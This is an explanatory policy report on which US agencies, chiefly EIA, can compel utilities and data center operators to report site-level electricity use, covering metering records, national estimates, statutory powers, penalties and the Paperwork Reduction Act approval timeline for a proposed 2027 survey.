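# Legal authority to compel facility-level electricity data from utilities and data center operators in the United States

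## Who knows how much electricity a data center uses, and why would a regulator want the figure?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses large computer systems. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that American data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption. (A terawatt-hour, TWh, is a million megawatt-hours, MWh. A site drawing one megawatt, MW, uses one MWh in an hour.) The total is an estimate even though meters record the electricity entering almost every site, often at several points, because the readings belong to utilities, landlords and tenants, and no federal agency routinely collects them. Regulators who want facility-level data, meaning figures for one identified site rather than a company,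 sector or state, therefore need either the cooperation of whoever holds the readings or a legal power to compel disclosure, and the usefulness of that power depends on which records it covers.

### The records along the line

A hypothetical campus uses 100 MW on average, or 876,000 MWh a year. On-site gas turbines supply 30 MW and the local utility supplies the other 70. Computers use 80 of the 100 MW, and cooling and power conversion use most of the rest. An AI developer rents most of the space and its computers use 60 MW, while a bank's computers use the other 20.

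The utility's share of the power arrives over the high-voltage network, which an independent grid operator runs in much of the country. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A grid operator's load data consist of substation readings taken every few seconds and hourly totals for each utility or other supplier with which it settles accounts. A large campus may have its own substation, in which case one series in these data effectively records the campus's load. The load of a 5 MW data center on an ordinary distribution line is combined with that of the shops and houses around it. The grid operator usually has no contract with the data center and learns of new sites mainly from the utility's forecasts.

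The utility's meter and bill come closer to what most regulators would want. The meter reading is accurate because bills are based on it, and for a large customer the meter typically stores a value every 15 minutes or every hour. The bill adds an account name, a service address and the month's highest demand. But the account may be in the name of a landlord or a company set up for the project, and one campus may have several accounts. In states with retail competition, a different company may sell the energy while the local utility still reads the meter. At the invented campus, the meter registers only 70 MW because the turbines are behind-the-meter generation, which means they make power on the customer's side of the meter and their output does not appear in the utility's sales records.

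On-site records belong to the operator, the company that runs the data center and may or may not own the building. Its main meters cover both the utility supply and the turbines, so they measure the full 100 MW. Further meters, at the backup power systems and often at each rack of servers, measure the 80 MW that reaches the computing equipment. Dividing 100 by 80 gives the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), 1.25. The operator can usually also split the 80 MW between its tenants, but it may not know what they are computing.

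The AI developer's logs can show the power draw of each server, and sometimes each chip, alongside the job running on it. No other record in the chain links electricity to a purpose such as training a model. However, the logs cover only 60 of the 100 MW, and they are software records that the developer, as the tenant, keeps and could edit. Where one company is both operator and tenant, a single demand could cover both sets of records.

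An output meter on the plant measures the turbines' 30 MW directly. Fuel records, which the gas supplier also holds, provide a cross-check. A turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's heat into electricity burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) per MWh, so a year at 30 MW takes roughly 2.2 trillion Btu. Estimating the data center's electricity use from fuel records requires knowing the turbines' efficiency and whether the plant sold any of its output to the grid.

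A regulator can get the 100 MW figure either from the operator or by adding the utility's 70 MW to the plant's 30 MW. A regulator who can get data only from the utility will undercount the campus's demand by 30 percent.

### Why the national figures are estimates

Utilities report their sales to the federal government, but the surveys sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation classes, as Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) explains, so a data center's consumption goes into the same total as that of offices or factories. Operators are reluctant to publish their own numbers. Researchers have therefore had to make estimates, and of the two most prominent recent ones, one starts from counts of equipment and the other from counts of buildings.

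The Berkeley Lab study starts from equipment. Market-research firms track how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship. Smith and colleagues turn shipments into a stock of working machines by assuming a lifetime, five years for servers with AI chips, and arrive at 30.9 million servers of all kinds in 2024. They then estimate what an average machine of each type draws over a year:

average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

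The national total is the per-machine figure multiplied by the number of machines, plus storage and networking equipment, scaled up by PUE to account for cooling and other overheads. In the reference case it reaches 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of forecast US consumption. The total ranges from 521 TWh, with every uncertain input set to lower it, to 843 TWh, with every one set to raise it.

Much of that spread comes from inputs that nobody outside the industry has measured at scale. In the reference case, servers used for inference (running a finished model to answer users) are busy 20 percent of the time by 2030 and draw 20 percent of their maximum rated power when idle. A server rated at 10 kilowatts that draws 7 when busy would then average 3 kilowatts, more than half of it drawn while idle. Raising both assumptions to 30 percent increases that server's average to 4.2 kilowatts and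 adds 133 TWh to the 2030 total. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20 percent idle figure, as did a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer whom the Berkeley researchers consulted. Other industry experts told them that idle power in commercial AI data centers could be as high as 50 percent.

Estimates for past years are uncertain too. The laboratory's previous edition put 2023 consumption at about 176 TWh, a figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) repeats. The update reports growth of 14 percent from 2023 to 2024, which implies roughly 168 TWh for 2023. Utilities had metered and billed that electricity long before the revision, which came mainly from changes to the count of chips shipped and the assumptions about inference servers.

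The second estimate starts from buildings. A Harvard-led team, publishing in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, identified 403 hyperscale data centers, the warehouse-sized sites that hold tens of thousands of servers. According to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026), the team combined a commercial database with satellite imagery of each site's size, then estimated each site's annual consumption from its capacity, size and operating hours. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports a central estimate of about 82 TWh for May 2024 through April 2025, around 1.8 percent of US consumption. The range was 68 to 99 TWh.

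The Harvard-led team's estimate of 82 TWh is compatible with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh because it excludes smaller data centers and any hyperscale site the team could not verify. The team estimated each site's electricity use, which the Berkeley model cannot do, but it still inferred those figures from the outside. Two buildings with the same footprint and listed capacity would presumably get similar figures even if one were half empty.

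Data from Virginia allow a rough check of the study's figures. The study's 142 sites there account for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because Dominion's covers one company's sales, a later period and data centers of every size, but Fortune also says the study's figures are probably undercounts. Dominion can estimate data centers' electricity use better than any satellite could, because it bills the customers.

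On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed replacing such estimates with an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

### What a regulator would do with the number

Grid planners care most about power at a given moment. When voltage dips, a data center may switch itself to backup supply. If a few large ones do so together, the network can lose hundreds of megawatts of demand at once, which is as hard for the grid to handle as losing a power plant. Amid concern over these transfers, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, filed separate proposals in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Engineers studying the problem need readings at the point of connection,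 taken seconds apart or more often, and each site's expected peak for years ahead.

An annual total is of little help in working out how much grid connection capacity data centers need. Berkeley Lab's figure of 649 TWh equals an average of 74,000 MW, but converting that to connection capacity requires guessing how much of their requested capacity data centers use. Smith and colleagues assume 50 percent, which doubles the figure to 148,000 MW, and they note that the real rate is not well documented.

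The concern about electricity prices is that utilities build plants and lines to serve a promised load, and other customers may have to cover the shortfall if a campus arrives late or at half its planned size. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports on an October 2026 filing on PJM in which the Department of Energy argued that continuously tracking whether a project enters service, shrinks or is canceled can help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. Monthly figures are probably frequent enough for this purpose, provided they include demand during the system's peak hours and the capacity that the customer reserved. A regulator could use a class total to set one price for data centers as a class, but would need an individual customer's figures to hold that customer to its contract.

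Environmental agencies can do more with annual data. The Harvard-led team multiplied each site's estimated consumption by the emissions of power plants in its region and estimated a total of 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide for the year. An annual MWh figure for each site would greatly improve that kind of inventory. The figure would be misleading for a campus like the invented one, which gets nearly a third of its power from gas burned on site, so fuel records matter too. An agency would need hourly data to test a company's claim to run on solar power.

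Oversight of large AI training sites is the newest of these purposes and the most demanding. A government tracking who can train the most capable models would want to know the size of a compute cluster and who is using it. A compute cluster is a group of AI chips at one site, networked to work on one task. Electricity is an appealing indicator because chips cannot run without it and because the utility, which has no stake in what the AI developer declares, records how much the site uses.

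Berkeley Lab assumes 80 percent utilization for training and 20 percent for inference. The 10-kilowatt server above would then average 6 kilowatts in training and 3 in inference, so the same annual total could come from one training cluster or from an inference cluster twice the size. To tell the two apart, an overseer would need readings at short intervals, the share of power that reaches the computers, and the tenant's identity. It is an open question whether even these records can confirm what an AI developer declares.

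### Who could ask, and on what terms

EIA, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, descends from an office that Congress set up in 1976 to analyze and forecast energy supply, according to *Information is Power* (2026), an ARI paper advocating data center reporting. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales of power for resale), and through them the grid operators. FERC member David LaCerte said in June 2026 that the commission would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to deal with its concerns about large loads (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). State utility commissions regulate retail sales to final users such as data centers, although many do little to regulate city-owned and cooperative utilities. The Commerce Department has no role in electricity regulation, but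 it controls exports of AI chips and can require companies to answer surveys about the country's industrial base under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

These bodies hold very different powers, and four questions bring out the differences.

The data a regulator can get depends on whom it has the power to compel. For the hypothetical campus, an order to utilities would capture the 70 MW they supply but miss the turbines' output. An order to building owners might reach a landlord who doesn't have the rack meter readings.

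Some legal powers let an agency demand only records that a company already keeps, while others let it prescribe a new form and require the company to file it every year. The difference matters most for the AI developer's server logs, because the developer decides what they record and when to delete them.

A utility or data center operator that refuses to provide the figure may face a daily fine, a court order, or no consequence. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that answering its three pilot surveys of data centers was voluntary.

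If a company reports a named data center's exact hourly electricity use to an agency on the promise that only statisticians will see it, the agency can be barred from giving the figure to a regulator who wants to act on it.

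## What can the Energy Information Administration force companies to report?

EIA ran its 2026 pilot surveys of data centers on a voluntary basis, although Congress gave the federal government the power half a century ago to compel some energy users to report. Lawson, Holt and Ratner's Congressional Research Service report, *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, links EIA's powers to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which many lawmakers blamed partly on a lack of federal data. The statutes of that period deal mostly with oil, gas and coal, but they still give EIA a strong case for compelling large data center operators to report their electricity use and a weaker one for compelling small operators, though the fines for refusing are low.

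### What the two 1974 statutes allow

Section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 (15 U.S.C. 772) covers persons engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". Under subsection (b), those who own or operate facilities or business premises must provide whatever reports, records and other data the agency prescribes by regulation or order. Under subsection (c), the agency can order any major energy consumer to answer specific questions, surveys or questionnaires, and can require the answers to be given under oath. EIA can therefore demand records that a company already keeps and require it to fill in new forms that EIA designs.

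Subsection (b) has a premises condition that subsection (c) lacks, which matters when a landlord, an operator and several tenants share a site. At the hypothetical 100 MW campus, the operator runs the building, so it easily falls under subsection (b). The AI developer whose computers use 60 MW might argue that subsection (b) doesn't cover it because it only rents space and operates no premises there. Under subsection (c), EIA would need to show only that the developer is a major consumer.

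EIA can check a company's answers by inspecting business premises at reasonable times, copying the records from which the company compiled its figures, and questioning anyone it thinks it needs to. It can also subpoena witnesses and documents. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

Subsection (g), which Congress added in 1976, allows EIA to require by rule that companies keep the records needed to determine whether they have complied. Such a rule could stop the AI developer from deleting its server logs, which it can otherwise do when it likes. EIA would first have to write the rule and explain why it needs server logs to check a report about electricity.

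Six weeks after the first act, Congress passed the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act (ESECA). Section 11 (15 U.S.C. 796) lets the agency require reports, by rule, from companies that produce, process, refine, pipe or distribute energy resources above the retail level. A typical data center does none of those things, but the section also lets the agency send written questions and requests for reports, by order, to "any person", who need not be a major consumer. Congress originally set these powers to expire in mid-1975, then postponed the date to the end of 1979, and removed it in 1978.

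ESECA defines energy information broadly, including energy consumption wherever it takes place and related matters such as costs, capital investment and corporate structure. EIA could reasonably ask who owns a campus, who rents it and how much its gas turbines produce. Questions about servers are also defensible, since servers account for most of the consumption and the voluntary questionnaire EIA (2026) launched in March covered server metrics. EIA would find it much harder to justify asking which AI model a tenant was training, because the definition extends only to matters "directly related" to energy.

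### How these powers came to EIA

Both statutes give their powers to the Federal Energy Administration, but Congress abolished that agency in 1977 and the powers passed to the Secretary of Energy. Section 205 of the Department of Energy Organization Act (*Energy Information Administration*, 42 U.S.C. 7135) requires the Secretary to delegate the gathering of energy information to EIA's administrator, who may then seek enforcement of the delegated powers in the Secretary's name. The delegation need not be exclusive, so the Secretary can also use the same powers through another office of the department.

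Section 205 also lets the administrator collect and analyze information without approval from any other officer of the department, and decide the substance of statistical reports without approval from any federal officer. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must still approve the questionnaire. The president appoints the administrator with the Senate's consent, so a president who opposed a data center survey could look for an administrator who also opposed it.

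Section 205 requires EIA to survey manufacturers' energy consumption at least once every four years, and residential and commercial energy use at least as often. It also makes EIA responsible for data on energy demand in general, so the fact that it does not mention data centers is a weak argument against surveying them. A 1976 amendment to the first 1974 act, now 15 U.S.C. 790a, lists the industrial and regional impacts of changing energy consumption among the subjects EIA's information system should cover. The growth of data centers in Virginia and Texas fits that description well.

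### Is a data center a "major" consumer?

Section 13 does not define "major", and no court has settled what it means. Congress covered "any phase" of energy supply, including by small fuel dealers, but only "major" consumption, which presumably excludes households and corner shops. The text gives little guidance on consumers larger than a corner shop but smaller than a steel mill.

Two nearby provisions help only a little. Subsection (h) requires the agency to avoid, as far as practicable, overly burdensome reporting by small businesses "required to submit reports". Congress evidently expected some small firms to report, but it may have been thinking of suppliers, since the only firms it named were small sellers of petroleum products. The preceding section of the Code (15 U.S.C. 771) uses the same phrase about major consumption, also without defining it. It gives the Comptroller General,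 who heads Congress's audit office, access to major consumers' records on subjects such as energy demand and environmental impacts. The Comptroller General can ask a company for energy information in writing, but can issue a subpoena only after a congressional committee adopts a resolution naming the company.

Since 1988, EIA has run a compulsory survey of manufacturers, Form EIA-846, every few years. In February 2026 it proposed a shorter annual version, Form EIA-847, with about 60 questions instead of more than 250. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* (2026) cites section 13(b) as authority for the new form. EIA planned to send it to 4,500 establishments and estimated the total work at 8,484 hours a year, or just under two hours each. In May, a follow-up notice in the Federal Register (2026) kept the same design.

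Most of those factories use energy but do not sell it, so section 13(b) covers them only if EIA regards them as major consumers. The notice sets no minimum level of consumption. It limits the survey to manufacturing, which includes commercial bakeries as well as steel mills. The questions cover energy purchases, spending, transfers in and out, and on-site generation, and a data center survey would need similar ones. If EIA can ask a mid-sized factory these questions, it should also be able to ask a data center that uses more electricity.

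The manufacturing survey is a limited precedent because Congress specifically ordered it. A later provision (42 U.S.C. 18775) also requires EIA to collect more detail on how large factories use heat. Congress has given no such order for data centers, so an operator could argue that the manufacturing survey rests on that special mandate and proves little about what EIA can require under section 13.

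EIA has already used section 13 to compel reports from energy users outside manufacturing, which answers part of this objection. In a form letter for late filers, the Department of Energy tells industrial, commercial and institutional coal users that section 13(b) requires them to complete a quarterly survey, Form EIA-3. EIA has also set limits by size. In a letter about another coal survey, Form EIA-8A, it says that one way a company can leave the survey is to stop holding more than 10,000 short tons of coal. Neither letter shows that a court would accept the same treatment of electricity users.

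The best counterexample to EIA's authority to compel data centers is its survey of commercial buildings, which building owners have been free to decline. Most official classifications place data centers closer to offices than to factories, and an operator could argue that EIA has never treated the owner of a commercial building as a major consumer. But section 205 does not compel anyone to answer either the commercial survey or the manufacturing one. If EIA can compel manufacturers under section 13, it probably chose to let building owners decline, which would have been sensible because the sample includes churches and small shops that nobody would call major consumers. That reasoning supports compelling a giant data center to report, but it gives much weaker support for compelling the operator of a server room in an office building.

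EIA probably can't rely instead on data centers' combined use, which is several percent of the country's electricity. The same reasoning would make every household a major consumer, because homes together use more than a third. Section 13 refers to a *person* engaged in major consumption, so EIA probably needs to address the size of each respondent. It can, however, count all of a company's sites together. A firm with forty 1 MW data centers is a single person using up to 40 MW.

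ESECA gives EIA another way to avoid the "major" requirement in section 13, because its power to question "any person" has no size test. The text of ESECA favors EIA, at least for a questionnaire that it issues by order. The order power expressly includes requests for reports, and ESECA describes its authority as independent of, and not limited by, any other. A company would object that Congress allowed regular reporting by rule only for energy suppliers, and that an annual survey of data centers is regular reporting even if EIA issues it by order. It would add that "major" in section 13 becomes pointless if EIA can ignore it by citing ESECA. EIA's February notice for the manufacturing survey, its newest survey of energy users, relied on section 13 and did not cite ESECA.

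Courts would not have to accept EIA's view of either statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may give weight to an interpretation an agency has held consistently. Nearly four decades of manufacturing surveys should therefore help EIA's case, though its voluntary building surveys may hurt it.

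The courts have come close to this question once, in February 2024, when a federal court in Texas blocked a compulsory EIA survey of cryptocurrency miners for 14 days. According to NCLA (2024), the legal group that represented the miners, the dispute was about OMB's emergency approval of the survey. *Bitcoin Magazine*'s *Resisting the EIA* raised a complaint closer to the present question, arguing that the agency had not made clear who had to respond. The restraining order did not settle the meaning of "major".

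### A 500 MW site and a 1 MW site

A 500 MW data center running at full load uses 4.38 million MWh a year. That is about a thousandth of all the electricity used in the United States and is comparable to the demand of a large aluminum smelter. A definition of major consumption that covers 4,500 sampled factories could hardly exclude this site. Its owner would do better to challenge the questions, the approval procedure or the choice of respondent. For example, an owner that leases only the shell of the building to an operator may not have the meter data, and EIA would have to send its order to the operator.

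It is less clear whether the 1 MW site is a major consumer. At full load it uses 8,760 MWh a year, about as much as 800 average homes and roughly two millionths of national electricity consumption. A large hospital can use more. If 1 MW is enough, many hospitals, universities and office towers are also major consumers, although EIA has never required them as a class to report. A local company whose only data center is this site could make a fairly strong argument that it is an ordinary commercial customer.

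EIA has nevertheless chosen a 1 MW threshold for the survey it proposed in November. Voltgrid News expects the survey to have 1,400 filers. The threshold applies to design capacity, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A half-empty site designed for 1 MW could therefore have to report while drawing 500 kilowatts or less, which weakens the claim that every filer is a major consumer.

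EIA can still defend the threshold. The manufacturing survey has no published minimum, so it may well include factories that use less than 8,760 MWh, and many small data centers belong to companies that would pass any size test. EIA would be safer relying on both ESECA and section 13 for an independent owner of one small site. A test based on a company's total consumption would also fit the wording of section 13 better than one based on each building's capacity.

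### What happens to a company that refuses

Section 13 does not set its own penalty amount, but a 1976 amendment applies ESECA's penalties to anyone who withholds information, disobeys an order to report or obstructs an inspection. ESECA's enforcement section (15 U.S.C. 797) sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The Department of Energy has since raised that maximum for inflation, and its *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) increased it from $12,937 to $13,273 for 2025.

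That is still the maximum penalty. The inflation formula compares each October's consumer price index with the previous October's, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an index for October 2025. The Department of Labor (2026), which must follow the same formula, announced that it would not adjust its own penalties for 2026.

The *Collection of Information* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR part 207) treat each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. A company that refused to comply for a year could owe about $4.8 million. The statute refers only to "each violation", so a company might also contest the daily count.

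Under the rules, the Department of Energy normally begins enforcement by serving a notice of probable violation. The company has 10 days to reply. If it misses the deadline without an extension, the department treats it as having conceded the facts. The department can then issue a remedial order, which takes effect immediately. The company has 10 days to appeal the order within the department. In urgent cases, the department can skip the notice and issue an order for immediate compliance, which the rules direct it to serve by telex or telegram.

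EIA and the Department of Energy must rely on the Department of Justice to sue for the penalty. The Department of Energy refers the case, and the Department of Justice decides whether to bring it. The Department of Energy may settle for a smaller sum. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court to order the company to report.

In *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act* (2025), the Department of Energy cut parts of these rules that it considered duplicates of the statute, despite objections from a law professor and the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group. The department maintained that violations could still lead to notices, penalties and appeals.

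The fine is trivial for a large operator. At an illustrative price of $60 per MWh, electricity for a 500 MW site running at full capacity costs $720,000 a day, and the maximum penalty would add less than 2 percent. Electricity for the 1 MW site costs $1,440 a day, so the same penalty would be about nine times its power bill. The maximum fine is therefore most burdensome for the companies with the best argument that section 13 does not cover them. The injunction is the more serious threat to a large company, because a court can punish defiance of its own order as contempt, and the $13,273 limit does not apply to contempt.

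Criminal law gives companies some added reason to respond and a stronger one to respond truthfully. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $5,000, which the regulation again counts daily. Lying on the form is a separate offense. EIA's notice on its compulsory surveys, which the American Public Power Association reproduces for one survey of utilities, warns that 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency false information. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. An operator would risk prosecution for knowingly reporting 60 MW for a 100 MW campus, but not for an honest metering mistake.

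EIA has little public record of enforcement. Much of the visible evidence consists of form letters to companies that have not filed. In one, for a monthly survey of oil and gas production, EIA says its staff have emailed and telephoned the company numerous times, and threatens further action to compel the production of its records. The coal letters put the penalty at $2,750 a day, while *The EIA-14 Survey Data Is Overdue*, Wilson's template for refiners, puts it at $10,949. No readily available public count shows how many cases EIA has referred to the Justice Department or how many companies have paid penalties. Nearly everyone may comply after a reminder, or EIA may seldom pursue those who don't. Unlike oil producers and refiners, which have filed these forms for decades, data center operators are not used to filing them, and some regard their electricity use as a trade secret.

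The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill before Congress that Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October, would require EIA to collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Companies that failed to report, or that filed incomplete or misleading reports, could be fined up to $1 million a day, about 75 times the current maximum. At the price assumed above, that is more than the 500 MW site spends on electricity each day.

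## What must a federal survey pass before anyone has to answer it?

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, EIA can penalize a company for ignoring a survey only if OMB, the White House budget office, has approved the questions. The data center survey that EIA proposed in November 2026 has completed only the first step of approval, and the rest will take until at least March 2027.

### Which requests need approval

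The *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* regulates the "collection of information", which it defines as asking ten or more persons identical questions or imposing identical reporting or recordkeeping requirements on them. Under OMB's regulation, Part 1320 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the total includes everyone an agency asks within any 12-month period, and the definition covers voluntary surveys as well as compulsory ones.

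An agency could in principle send the same questions to nine data center companies without OMB's approval, and nine of the largest might account for a good part of the industry's electricity use. But OMB also counts independent entities to which a company is likely to forward the questions, including separately incorporated subsidiaries. Some campuses belong to companies set up for the project, so nine letters asking for site-level figures could easily reach more than nine persons. OMB also presumes that questions addressed to most of an industry reach at least ten persons. A letter to one operator about one campus generally needs no approval.

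The act doesn't cover state agencies' own surveys, so a state utility commission can question every data center in its state without involving OMB. A federal agency can't avoid review by paying a state to ask the questions, because the regulation also covers collections that an agency sponsors through a contract or cooperative agreement. State governments count as persons under the act, so a federal agency would normally also need approval to request the same records from ten state commissions.

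### From the first notice to the control number

An agency must first review its own proposal. Federal regulations (eCFR) require it to explain why it needs the information, estimate how long the survey will take to answer and, where appropriate, test the questions in a pilot. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register and gives the public 60 days to comment on the need for the survey, the time estimate and the questions.

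After considering the comments, the agency sends the form to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, along with a statement of its legal authority and a summary of the comments and its responses. It also publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment to OMB. The agency has no deadline for publishing the second notice after the first.

OMB has 60 days to decide, counted from the submission or the second notice, whichever is later. Under *Public Printing and Documents*, title 44 of the U.S. Code, it must allow at least 30 days for comments before deciding. It can approve the form, but if it refuses or orders changes, it must publish its reasons. If OMB misses the deadline, the agency can treat the form as approved and use it for up to a year.

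Approval comes with a control number, which the agency must display on the form. The number lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency must seek public comments again and apply at least 60 days before it expires. In August 2025, for example, EIA asked for comments on extending ten electric power surveys for another three years. An agency also needs OMB's approval to change the questions substantially before the number expires.

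### What OMB looks for

The agency must show that its form is the least burdensome way to do the agency's job, does not duplicate information it can already get, and has "practical utility." For general statistics, practical utility means that the agency can show actual uses for the data. eCFR's *§ 1320.5 General requirements* also directs OMB to weigh the form's burden against its practical utility.

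EIA should be able to defend the burden of the data center survey. Voltgrid News reports that EIA estimates the survey would take 1,400 respondents a total of 12,200 hours a year and cost $1,158,268. That is about $830 per respondent, or roughly what a 1 MW site running at full load would spend on electricity in 14 hours at $60 per MWh. The survey would still take each respondent 8.7 hours, more than four times as long as the new manufacturing survey.

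Duplication may become a harder question. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require EIA to revise Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, to cover computing sites. If the president signs it, operators could argue that EIA should get the figures from utilities. EIA could answer that the utilities' figures would leave out behind-the-meter generation.

OMB asks agencies for a special justification for some kinds of request, including those that require companies to report more than once a quarter. This makes monthly reporting harder to get approved, though EIA already runs monthly electricity surveys and a daily one. The condition applies to how often companies file, so EIA could ask for a year's hourly meter readings in one annual report. It would then have to justify the work of preparing and checking 8,760 readings per meter.

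An agency that asks about trade secrets must have procedures to protect the answers. It must also specially justify any requirement to keep most kinds of business records for more than three years. EIA would also need OMB's approval for a general rule requiring AI developers to preserve their server logs.

OMB treats a survey as necessary if a statute specifically mandates it, but still reviews the details that Congress left to the agency. The Form 861 revision would qualify if the bill becomes law. EIA would conduct its proposed survey of operators under its general powers, so OMB could find the survey unnecessary.

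### If the form has no valid number

Section 3512 of the act bars penalties for failing to comply with a covered collection that lacks a valid control number. It also bars them if the agency fails to tell respondents that they need not answer a form without one. A company can raise this defense at any point in an agency proceeding or court case, even if it never objected when the form arrived.

The act defines a penalty to include fines, damages and equitable relief (court orders such as injunctions). An operator with this defense would therefore avoid both EIA's daily fine and a court order to report.

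The protection does not excuse a company from a duty that a statute itself imposes. eCFR's *§ 1320.6 Public protection* gives filing tax returns as an example. Section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act probably doesn't create such a duty, because it lets EIA decide whom to survey and what to ask. Congress could create one by specifying in a statute which data center operators must report and what they must tell EIA.

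### Faster routes and exemptions

An agency can ask for emergency clearance if it needs the information before the normal process would finish and the information is essential to its mission. It must also show one of the following:

- The normal process is reasonably likely to cause public harm.
- An unanticipated event has occurred.
- The normal process is likely to disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or a court.

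An agency requesting emergency processing tells OMB how quickly it needs a decision, and OMB can waive the usual notice. Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days from when OMB received the request. eCFR's *§ 1320.13 Emergency processing* still gives the limit as 90 days, although Congress doubled it in 1996. Agencies follow the statute. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration asked for 180 days in its notice *Agency Request for Emergency Processing of Collection of Information*.

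Emergency clearance could cover one round of an annual survey, but EIA would need ordinary approval to repeat the survey. EIA would also struggle to call the growth of data centers unanticipated after years of forecasts. Its use of emergency clearance to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 led to a lawsuit. A bill that gave EIA a short deadline for its first data center survey would better justify emergency clearance.

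EIA used a different shortcut, called a generic clearance, for its 2026 pilots. OMB approves a program of similar small studies in advance, so each one can skip the full process. EIA can't compel answers under a generic clearance, which is why, according to the agency, the pilots were voluntary. It planned to complete two rounds by September 30, the second covering at least three more states, and to use the results to improve the questions for a compulsory survey.

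According to eCFR's *§ 1320.4 Coverage*, an agency that has opened a case file on a particular company needs no approval to investigate it. Lawsuits, criminal investigations and intelligence activities are also exempt. EIA could use the investigation exemption to check whether one operator had lied on its form. It could not open 1,400 case files to send everyone the same questions, because the exemption excludes inquiries aimed at an industry.

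If OMB refuses a FERC information collection or orders changes to it, FERC's members can override the decision by majority vote. Under eCFR's *§ 1320.15 Independent regulatory agency override authority*, FERC must explain its vote, and OMB must then issue a control number valid for up to three years. Only independent agencies run by a board or commission have this power, so EIA lacks it.

FERC may be reluctant to use the override. A February 2025 executive order requires the chairmen of independent agencies to consult regularly with OMB and submit significant regulations for White House review. It also lets OMB set performance standards for them and, where the law allows, restrict spending on particular activities. The order can't repeal the override, but it gives commissioners more reason to avoid conflict with OMB.

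### How two recent EIA surveys fared

EIA published its first notice for the annual manufacturing survey on February 9, 2026, and took comments for 60 days, until April 10. It published the second notice in the Federal Register 25 days later, on May 5. That notice left the burden estimate unchanged and gave the public until June 4 to comment to OMB. EIA already had decades of experience with a longer version of the survey, so it may have had little to revise.

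The utility disconnections survey, Form EIA-112, met more resistance. EIA announced it on June 20, 2024. It wanted utilities to report monthly counts of final notices, disconnections and reconnections related to unpaid household bills, and it planned to publish figures for individual utilities. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, joined associations of public gas systems and rural electric cooperatives in asking EIA to drop the survey. They argued that the data were unnecessary, would be burdensome to report and would not serve EIA's stated purpose of informing energy assistance programs.

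EIA rejected most of these arguments by email and published its second notice on October 11 with the survey unchanged. The American Public Power Association then took its case to OMB, focusing on small utilities. It asked OMB to raise the reporting threshold, or at least exempt utilities selling less than 200,000 MWh, which it said EIA had apparently intended to exempt.

The utilities' objections had therefore not changed the form before it reached OMB. Their change of approach is probably a better guide to what data center operators will do. An operator that can't persuade EIA to abandon the survey may ask it to raise the 1 MW threshold instead.

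### A calendar for the data center survey

EIA's first comment period runs from November 27, 2026 to January 26, 2027. In the two earlier surveys, EIA published its second notice 25 days after the first comment period ended for manufacturing and 53 days after it ended for disconnections. The dates below are rough estimates based on those intervals. They move weekend publication dates to Monday and assume that EIA submits the form to OMB on the day of the second notice.

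| Step in 2027 | If EIA takes 25 days | If EIA takes 53 days |
|---|---|---|
| First comment period closes | January 26 | January 26 |
| EIA publishes second notice | February 22 | March 22 |
| Second comment period closes | March 24 | April 21 |
| OMB's 60 days end | April 23 | May 21 |

OMB could decide as soon as the second comment period closes. EIA would normally have to give companies at least 30 days to answer, so the earliest realistic deadline is late April, and June or later is more likely. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, which leaves room for delay. It may need that time if operators and landlords disagree about who should report for a shared building. EIA did not say in the first notice whether answering will be compulsory, but it will have to when it sends out the form.

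If OMB approves the survey for three years in spring 2027, EIA can run it in 2027, 2028 and 2029. EIA would then need to start the renewal in late 2029, so the administration that takes office in January 2029 would decide whether the survey continues. If OMB lets its deadline pass, EIA could be sure of only one annual round before it had to apply again.

### Quality control or a veto?

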